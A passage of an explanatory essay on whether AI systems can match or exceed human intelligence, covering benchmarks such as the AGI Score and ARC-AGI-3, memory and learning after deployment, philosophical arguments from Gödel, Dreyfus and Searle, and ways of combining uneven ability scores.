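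The company Artificial Analysis uses such penalties in a test called AA-Omniscience, where scores run from −100 to 100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in autumn 2026, with 54. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, one model could get 54 by answering 77% of the questions correctly and 23% incorrectly, and another could get it by answering 54% correctly and declining the rest. The first model would be much less trustworthy, so the total alone doesn't measure self-knowledge.

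Today's models may also lack the ability to observe their own workings. Researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations rather than by observing itself.

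People do this too. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical. Shoppers strongly preferred the one on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed an experiment in 2025 that a model could not pass by repeating what people say. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside the network, then added it during an unrelated conversation and asked the model if it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one when he had added nothing. That is unreliable, but the table predicted no self-knowledge at all. Nobody can run the same experiment on people, so there is no human score for comparison.

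### The AGI Score

The 2018 table has no row for memory, speed or learning. Hendrycks and colleagues' test, with its ten abilities worth 10 points each, covers more of these. They call the total the AGI Score. These are their results for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
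| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that came up earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
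| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 made most of its gains in reasoning, mathematics, hearing, sight and reading, and none in long-term memory or speed. Its speed score is low because the points are split among ten skills. Both models earned points for reading, writing and doing simple arithmetic quickly, but none for the other seven skills, such as reacting to a signal or comparing two sounds.

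The scores are fairly rough. Some skills are worth only one point, people decide by hand whether a model has earned it, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may disagree. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a robot's sensors or motors. They also say that 100% represents a person who is highly proficient in everything tested, so many people with a degree would presumably score lower.

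In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas one that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to intelligence. He suggests basing the weights partly on how strongly each ability relates to the general factor in people. His example gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and reading and writing, 8% each to sight and hearing, 7% each to the two kinds of long-term memory, and 6% to speed.

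With these weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%. This is awkward for Reynolds, because his weights lower the penalty for having no long-term memory storage, the gap he considers most serious. The problem comes from using human data, since people who can't store memories are so rare that differences between people are little guide to how much that ability matters.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same two totals that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cited in April. Nobody seems to have published a total for the leading models of 2026, so other tests are the only way to judge their progress on the missing 43 points.

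### Memory and learning after deployment

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it, so conversations don't change them. The model can use what it learned in training and whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. GPT-5 therefore scored zero on questions such as "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?", and Hendrycks and colleagues compare this limitation to amnesia.

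*Position* (2026), a paper on memory and AGI, compares what language models have to implicit memory, the kind people use for skills that have become automatic, such as riding a bicycle. The models lack explicit memory, which stores facts and events that people can deliberately recall and depends on a brain region called the hippocampus. Someone who works out 17 × 6 may use explicit memory to recall what multiplication means and that 7 × 6 is 42. The paper argues that long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and knowledge of one's own thinking rely heavily on explicit memory and can't come from statistical learning alone.

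The evidence for this last claim is weak. In 1953 surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. He could form almost no new memories of facts or events after that, but two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100. His case shows that a mind can reason well while forming almost no new explicit memories. It doesn't show that a mind could do without explicit memory altogether, because he still had memories from his earlier life. Language models also write out intermediate steps when they reason, and that text can serve some of the functions that the paper attributes to explicit memory.

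Developers can compensate for the missing storage in several ways. The simplest is to put everything relevant into the context window. In the standard design, the network compares each piece of text with every earlier piece, so 1,000 words require about 500,000 comparisons and 100,000 words about 5 billion. Engineers have reduced this computation in various ways, but Hendrycks and colleagues think relying on the context window will fail for tasks that build up weeks of context. Developers can also save notes or past conversations in a database. When the user asks something, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the context window.

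Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. Reynolds proposes exposing them by teaching a model something, closing the session, and asking about it a day later without giving the model access to its notes. That would show whether the model itself has learned, but it seems too strict as a test of what the whole system can do. People also rely on diaries and calendars, and a user who wants an assistant to remember an appointment won't care where it stores the date.

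The difference between saving notes and changing the network matters more for skills than for facts. A person can look up an appointment in a diary but can't become a violinist by reading notes about last week's practice. A model that has worked on a company's software for a month can save a list of its mistakes, and reading the list may help it avoid them, but it won't have the fluency that comes from changing the network.

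Some researchers are trying to change the network. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a small model read a passage, write out some of its implications, and then train itself on what it had written. It answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again. Training directly on the passage gave 33.5%, barely better than no training. But as the model learned new passages, it got worse at the earlier ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because all of a network's knowledge shares the same weights, so adjusting them for a new fact can damage an old one.

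Companies can also retrain a model on data from its many users. In 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor described a model that suggests what a programmer might type next. They retrained it on whether users accepted its suggestions and released new versions several times a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is learning after deployment, but it is closer to a company improving its product than to a person learning a job, because every user gets the same model.

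AI systems are catching up with humans at remembering facts, mostly by storing them outside the network. They are still far behind at acquiring skills on their own over months, and this gap is poorly measured. *A Definition of AGI* tests recall over hours or days, and researchers have only recently begun to build detailed tests of long-term memory for AI agents, such as *AMA-Bench* (2026).

### Learning an unfamiliar game

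GPT-5 also lost points on tasks where it had to discover a rule from examples or feedback. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to measure this kind of learning. It consists of simple-looking games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn how the game responds, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve all the games, though this doesn't mean that everyone solved every game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and its standard for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it.

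At the launch in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the summer, according to The Decoder, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these results are on the foundation's standard harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. For a game, it shows the model the current position, passes the model's move to the game, and repeats with the new position. It also determines how much of the past the model sees each time, which matters a great deal because the model remembers nothing by itself. With the standard harness, a model can keep notes, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move.

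ARC Prize also tested Astra with what it calls a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets too long. The results were very different:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
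| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no extra reasoning on OpenAI's features than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. It also acknowledges that The Next Web's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

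OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about harnesses in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. With settings that kept its reasoning and condensed its older context, Sol solved all six levels. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same simple setup for every company's models, and that it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

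Both positions are reasonable. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. On that view, Astra's ability to learn a new game was already close to human level, and most of its remaining difficulty on the standard harness came from poor memory.

Astra's efficiency supports this. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. Astra wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, how they affected each other and what to do next. In a different setup, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs to navigate a maze, fight guards and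 predict their patrols. The human players had no such tools, so results from that setup aren't directly comparable with theirs.

On these games, the gap has closed with one harness and is closing fast with the other. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day say AGI arrived at about this time, and perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to conclude that existing systems counted as AGI only if judged by task performance, not by how efficiently they learn. Its evidence on learning was a best score of 24% on an earlier ARC benchmark, so its conclusion about learning should be reassessed.

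The games are still much simpler than most of what people learn. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. A new employee, by contrast, has to work out what a job involves from colleagues who disagree about it, while the job changes. Astra's notes on the standard harness also last for only one game, so a high score doesn't show that playing nine games would help it play a tenth.

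## Are some human abilities out of reach of any machine?

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he thought most of the claims were generalisations from the machines people had seen. Those machines were ugly, did one narrow job each and were useless for anything slightly different, so people concluded that every machine must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

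Turing thought many of these limitations came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were rare, and a machine with so little memory can't behave in many different ways. His explanation fits some items on the list very well, such as learning from experience, which Samuel's checkers program was doing within a decade. Mueller and Massaron made a similar mistake when they rated machines low on language in 2018, because they judged machines' potential by programs that matched keywords.

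Other items are harder to test. Turing suspected that many of the claims were really about consciousness. If somebody describes how a machine could do one of these things, the critic usually replies that the method is too mechanical to count.

His diagnosis answers only arguments based on past machines. Other arguments are meant to show that future machines will be limited too. The proposed limits concern what machines can do, what they can be (for example, whether they can be conscious), or only whether one method of building them can work. Only a limit on what machines can do would directly prevent them from surpassing human performance.

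### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof exact enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S could prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore can't prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

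The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A computer that does mathematics works as a formal system, so if it is consistent, there is a true sentence G that it can't prove.
2. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
3. So no computer can do everything that a human mathematician can.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can reproduce.

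Premise 2 is the weak point, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already noted in 1960. The mathematician can see that G is true only if she knows that S is consistent. Otherwise, all she can prove is

$$\text{Con}(S) \rightarrow G$$

where $\text{Con}(S)$ means that S is consistent. But S can prove this too. She has an advantage only if she can tell that S is consistent, and people are not always good at this. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that they led to a contradiction. A formal system that matched a mathematician's abilities would be far more complicated than Frege's.

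Turing had answered the same objection using his own theorem about computers. For any machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, we can build a second machine, D, that asks M whether D will ever answer "yes". D then answers "yes" if M replies "no", and answers "no" to everything if M replies "yes". M must therefore either get the question wrong or never answer it. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person who finds a question that one machine can't answer correctly has beaten only that machine, and another machine might answer it correctly.

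People have a similar limit. Nobody can correctly answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", although a bystander can say afterwards what the right answer was. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a preprint that applies Gödel's result to language models, also accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it works as a finite formal system.

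Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would apply only to computers, not to every possible machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system. If the brain relies on special quantum processes, engineers might build something else that uses them. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers later adds that we can infer little about a mind's intelligence from the fact that it is a computation. If human minds are computations, so are those of mice, and the theorem doesn't show that Einstein was near the top of the range of intelligence that computations can have.

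The theorem also has little effect on ordinary mathematical performance. A program that can't prove its own sentence G might still solve every problem that mathematicians have solved, and many that they haven't. Every proof that computers have verified in Lean is a proof within a formal system.

### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument as a series of premises, which come down to these:

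1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Mathematics can't model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

The behaviour of a complex system, as they define it, depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over time or over many cases loses essential information. Small errors in a model also grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, it will be about a million times as large after 40 days.

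Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that no known mathematical method can model such systems. Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they don't give a proof of that kind. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of models, but they dismiss the more radical discovery their opponents would need, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

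His objection to premise 3 is more important. In Rapaport's terms, emulating a brain means reproducing its internal workings in great detail, while simulating one only requires producing the same kind of behaviour, by any means. Human intelligence covers a wide range, so a machine only has to get within that range and does not have to predict what a particular person will say. Similarly, a computer model of the atmosphere still produces realistic storms after a few weeks, even though they no longer match the real ones.

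Landgrebe and Smith also hold that a machine acting in the real world needs extremely accurate predictions, because the world is itself a complex system. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that people drive with incomplete knowledge and have accidents, so the sensible question is whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Incomplete models may even be necessary, because a mind that tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act.

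One of their claims was specific enough to check. According to Rapaport, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models can now pass for people in short typed chats. Rapaport accepted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave appropriate responses but denied that it understood them, which is a different objection about what the machine is like inside. He also doubted that statistical learning would be enough by itself and expected researchers to combine it with other methods.

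### Skills that nobody can put into rules

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell. His best-known example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve. The radius of the curve that will keep her balanced is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

where $v$ is her speed, $\theta$ is the angle at which she is leaning, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and an angle of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off. Philosophers call the knowledge that the cyclist does have tacit knowledge.

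In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts mostly respond to a situation as a whole and don't work through rules. Even if someone wrote down rules for a skill, people would need judgement to know when each rule applied, and rules for that judgement would raise the same problem again. Dreyfus concluded that a computer can't have the skill because it can only apply rules.

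Dreyfus's objection was strong against the AI of his time, which relied largely on rules written by programmers. It does not rule out machines that learn. AlphaZero's programmers could not have explained what makes its best moves good, and its network cannot produce an explanation either. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system that works without symbolic rules, such as a network of simple connected units. An artificial system could then work that way too.

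A computer calculates the output of every unit in a neural network by fixed rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for playing chess or riding a bicycle. A defender might object that the network is still following rules. A cyclist's neurons also obey the laws of physics, though, and this doesn't prevent the cyclist from having tacit knowledge.

Dreyfus's argument therefore limits one method of building AI, but tacit knowledge can still cause practical problems for others. People can't put this knowledge into words, so text contains fewer traces of it for a model to learn from. A machine may have to learn it from recordings or from its own practice, which is slow for robots. Dreyfus came to accept that neural networks avoid some of his criticisms, but he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they had something like human bodies and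 needs.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a machine could match it in principle. But they claim to prove that no one can build such a machine in practice by training it on human behaviour. They argue that the problem is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows explosively as the problem gets larger. For example, a method that needs $2^n$ steps for a problem of size $n$ would take about 40,000 years at $n = 100$ on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second.

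They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, the data contain no errors, and she can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find an algorithm $A$ such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

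Here $s$ is a situation that can be described in at most $n$ symbols, $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the distribution the situations come from, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation $s$. If 5 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time. The algorithm has to do better than that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can be small but must not shrink too quickly as the descriptions get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this modest goal is out of reach.

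In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) explains how the proof works and where he thinks it fails. The proof starts from a puzzle that researchers know to be intractable. The puzzle consists of strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that worked on any data, she could apply it to these strings and see whether the resulting program beat chance. This would efficiently solve an intractable puzzle, so she can't have such a method.

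However, she only needs a method that works on human behaviour, not one that works on all possible data. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learning method might exploit this structure and still be useless on the puzzle's strings.

He shows the problem by applying the same proof to other tasks. The mathematics would be the same if Dr. Ingenia wanted to recognise objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to do this years ago. The proof would even show that no machine could learn to separate dark images from bright ones. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the cases that matter.

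A repaired proof might focus on the parts of human behaviour that are hardest to learn. People can carry out complicated procedures, such as encryption, whose results look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that learning might be much easier if the data included the intermediate steps. If the data left out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but that wouldn't be an interesting failure. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is tractable, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle without being feasible.

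The proof does not yet succeed, and even if it did, it would apply only to machines that imitate people. A machine can surpass people without behaving like them, as AlphaZero did in chess, so this argument, too, would limit at most one method.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument that a computer can't understand anything. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the instructions and passes out other characters. The instructions are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle argued as follows:

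1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. A mind grasps what its symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to grasp their meaning, as the man in the room shows.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system. A person can understand English even though no single neuron does, and in the same way the man, the book and the notes together might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics think the memorised program might then understand Chinese without the man knowing it. Philosophers still disagree.

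The dispute matters less to whether AI can surpass people than Searle's starting assumption that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Given that assumption, his argument can't show that there are questions a computer can't answer. It also doesn't apply to every machine, because Searle himself, as quoted by Rapaport, holds that our bodies and brains are machines.

A year later Ned Block described a different machine that behaves intelligently without having a mind. It stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up a suitable next line. Nobody could build it, because even ten sensible choices for each word would give $10^{200}$ conversations of 200 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But if such a machine is conceivable, good answers don't guarantee intelligence in Block's sense.

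Chalmers sets both arguments aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. He argues that a system that produces the outputs of a superintelligence will transform the world whether or not it is conscious or truly intelligent. This definition separates the practical question from the one Searle and Block raise, without refuting either of them. Learning that a machine understands nothing would not reassure someone who fears that it will outperform scientists or generals.

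One could also claim that a machine's lack of understanding will eventually show in its answers. People can test that claim, because it is about performance. Turing imagined such a test in reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal the brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. An examiner questions a machine about its sonnet, and the machine explains that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day", and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, even though Christmas is one. Teachers use questions like these to find out whether a pupil has understood something or merely memorised it. Turing thought that anyone who rejected all such evidence would have to doubt that other people think.

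### Bodies, communities and souls

Some critics say that AI leaves out the parts of intelligence that depend on having a body and interacting with other people. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger point out that children start to learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and that abstract reasoning later builds on this. Language models learn patterns in text, which represents only a small part of humanity. About 80% of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that AI systems do not cooperate, form social bonds or take part in shared moral reasoning.

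The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made a related argument about bodies in a response to Chalmers. Chalmers replies that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can include them. They could give an AI a robotic body and let it live among other intelligent systems, or simulate a body and its surroundings along with the mind. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values would slow a machine's progress, because values depend on a rich environment, but this would not apply to a machine that had one.

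The reply shows that the obstacle isn't permanent, but it makes the task sound easier than it is. Robots are still poor at most household jobs, and no one knows how much of a human childhood a machine would need. But some of what people learn through bodily experience may be learnable without it. People blind from birth, for example, know a good deal about colours from what others tell them.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger could accept all this and still say that today's machines don't belong to a community. They write that there is no evidence that machines can take part in the collective, embodied and ethical side of thinking. Some of this concerns behaviour. Programs can already exchange messages, divide up a job and check one another's work, and researchers can measure whether this improves the results. But forming a friendship or being accountable for a promise takes more than producing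 the right messages, so a machine might perform well and still do neither.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a document two Vatican departments published in January 2025, describes human intelligence as a capacity of the whole person, who is a unity of body and soul, lives in relationships with others and seeks truth and goodness. It holds that only a person can be a moral agent in the full sense. It accepts that AI can perform sophisticated tasks, sometimes faster or better than people, but denies that this amounts to thinking. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

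Turing considered an older religious argument, that thinking requires an immortal soul and God has given souls only to people. He replied that this seemed to restrict God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to a machine, or to an elephant with a suitable brain. People who built thinking machines would then be providing homes for souls that God created, as parents do. A believer could answer that God is free to do this but has not done so. Neither view of the soul implies that a machine will fail at a particular task. *Antiqua et Nova* limits what a machine can be, but its position is compatible with machines that outperform people at most kinds of work.

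### Two arguments that a machine could match people

These replies remove reasons to think that human abilities are out of reach, but they don't show that machines can attain them. Chalmers offers two arguments that machines can. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight. People can plan and test ideas deliberately, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence too, and probably much faster.

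The main weakness of this argument is that evolution may have been extremely lucky. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one planet in a billion billion. Its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, since nobody is on the other planets to notice the failures. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in response to Chalmers. Chalmers agrees with them that the considerable intelligence of octopuses, which evolved separately from ours, is better evidence. But he concludes that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

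Chalmers relies mainly on an argument from brain emulation, which has three steps. First, the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to natural laws. Second, people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a brain behaves. Third, a system that behaves like a human brain has human-level intelligence, if we define intelligence by behaviour. If this argument is right, no human ability is out of reach of every machine, because the emulation would have all of them.

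Landgrebe and Smith would reject the second step, but an emulation doesn't have to predict what any real person will do. Chalmers allows a century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections well, another for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its environment. He admits these are rough guesses. One could also reject the first step by holding that a non-physical mind affects the brain in ways no machine can copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is not physical, but sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways an emulation couldn't reproduce.

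Chalmers acknowledges that making an emulation of an average brain more accurate would not raise it above average human intelligence. But he suggests that emulations could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and could help to find other methods of building AI that developers could keep improving. An emulated scientist who ran a thousand times as fast as a living one would do ten years of thinking in less than four days. There is also little reason to think human intelligence is at or near the maximum possible, since the human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

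Neither argument shows that a machine would be conscious. Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind like ours, but this is a separate claim, and Searle would deny it. If a machine matched people by entirely different means, its behaviour alone would not show whether it was conscious.

The arguments also don't show that today's methods are sufficient. Evolution worked on animals that had to survive in the physical world, and an emulation would copy a working brain. Neither process resembles training a network to predict text and then rewarding it for correct answers. In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he considered it more likely than not before 2100. He also noted that every approach to AI had begun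 with optimistic predictions and run into unexpected difficulties. Someone can therefore agree that machines could eventually have every human ability and still expect AI systems to lack some of these abilities for a long time.

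## Can a system with gaps be more intelligent than a human?

If AI systems continue to lack some human abilities, a system might be far ahead of people on most dimensions and well behind on a few. Kevin Kelly thinks it would make no sense to ask whether such a system is more intelligent than a person. In The Technium, he compares the scale of intelligence to the old "ladder" of evolution, with fish near the bottom and people at the top. Every species alive today has an equally long line of successful ancestors, so the ladder is a myth, and he thinks the scale of intelligence is one too. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He says squirrels remember where they hid several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human ability.

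Kelly also denies that human minds are general-purpose. They evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so he places them in a corner of the space of possible minds rather than at its centre. He expects every mind to involve trade-offs, as all engineering does. A Swiss army knife does many jobs passably, but a proper saw or screwdriver does its own job better. Machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

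His animal examples show only that some pairs of minds can't be clearly ranked by intelligence. It may be impossible to say whether a parrot is more intelligent than a horse, but few people would hesitate to rank a horse above an earthworm.

### Better on every dimension

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a Princeton University blog post. Playing center field in baseball takes many skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them and is therefore a better center fielder. Similarly, a machine that was better than a person at every component of intelligence would be more intelligent.

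This is dominance, and it makes the choice of weights irrelevant. If the machine's score $x_i$ is higher than the person's score $y_i$ on every dimension $i$, then

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \sum_i w_i y_i$$

for any positive weights $w_i$. Someone who thinks memory matters ten times as much as reasoning will agree about who is ahead with someone who thinks the opposite. So "smarter than humans" does have a meaning in at least this case, and Kelly's strongest claim is wrong.

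A reader of Felten's post objected that we know the skills that make up playing center field quite well and can measure them objectively, but may not know the components of intelligence nearly as well. This limits what anyone could prove, because a machine might lead on every dimension psychologists have listed and still be worse at something nobody has thought of testing.

Dominance is also very hard to achieve. Take two minds that are evenly matched on ten independent dimensions, so that each is equally likely to be ahead on any one of them. The chance that the first mind is ahead on all ten is

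$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

Correlations between abilities make it much more likely that one person is ahead of another on all of them. Suppose we pick two people at random from a population in which every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, as in the earlier example with four tests, and scores follow a bell curve. The chance that the first person is ahead on all $n$ abilities is $1/(n+1)$, which is 1 in 11 for ten abilities.

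A machine can be much more intelligent than a person and still do worse on some dimension. If it has a 99% chance of beating the person on each of ten independent dimensions, it has about a 90% chance of beating them on all ten. If we instead divide intelligence into 70 narrow abilities, as detailed versions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory do, and keep the same assumptions, the chance of beating them on all 70 falls to about 49%. The more finely we divide intelligence, the more likely we are to find something the machine does worse.

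Most of us would say that people are more intelligent than squirrels and bats, even though squirrels are better at finding buried acorns and bats can echolocate. Requiring a system to match us on every dimension is therefore stricter than what we ordinarily mean by "more intelligent." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with critics that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that more computing hardware won't always produce more of it. But they note that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still an obvious gap between people and chimpanzees. They conclude that a similar gap could open between machines and us. The comparison shows that such a gap is possible without a single scale of intelligence, but it doesn't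 show that one will open.

### How to combine uneven scores

Without dominance, the answer depends on how one combines the scores. Suppose a person scores 100 on each of ten abilities, and a system scores 150 on nine of them and 10 on the last. Four common rules give these totals:

| Rule | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 100 | 136 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 100 | 114 |
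| Harmonic mean: divide ten by the sum of the reciprocals | 100 | 62.5 |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 100 | 10 |

The system is well ahead on the first rule and hopelessly behind on the last. All four belong to one family, the generalized means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

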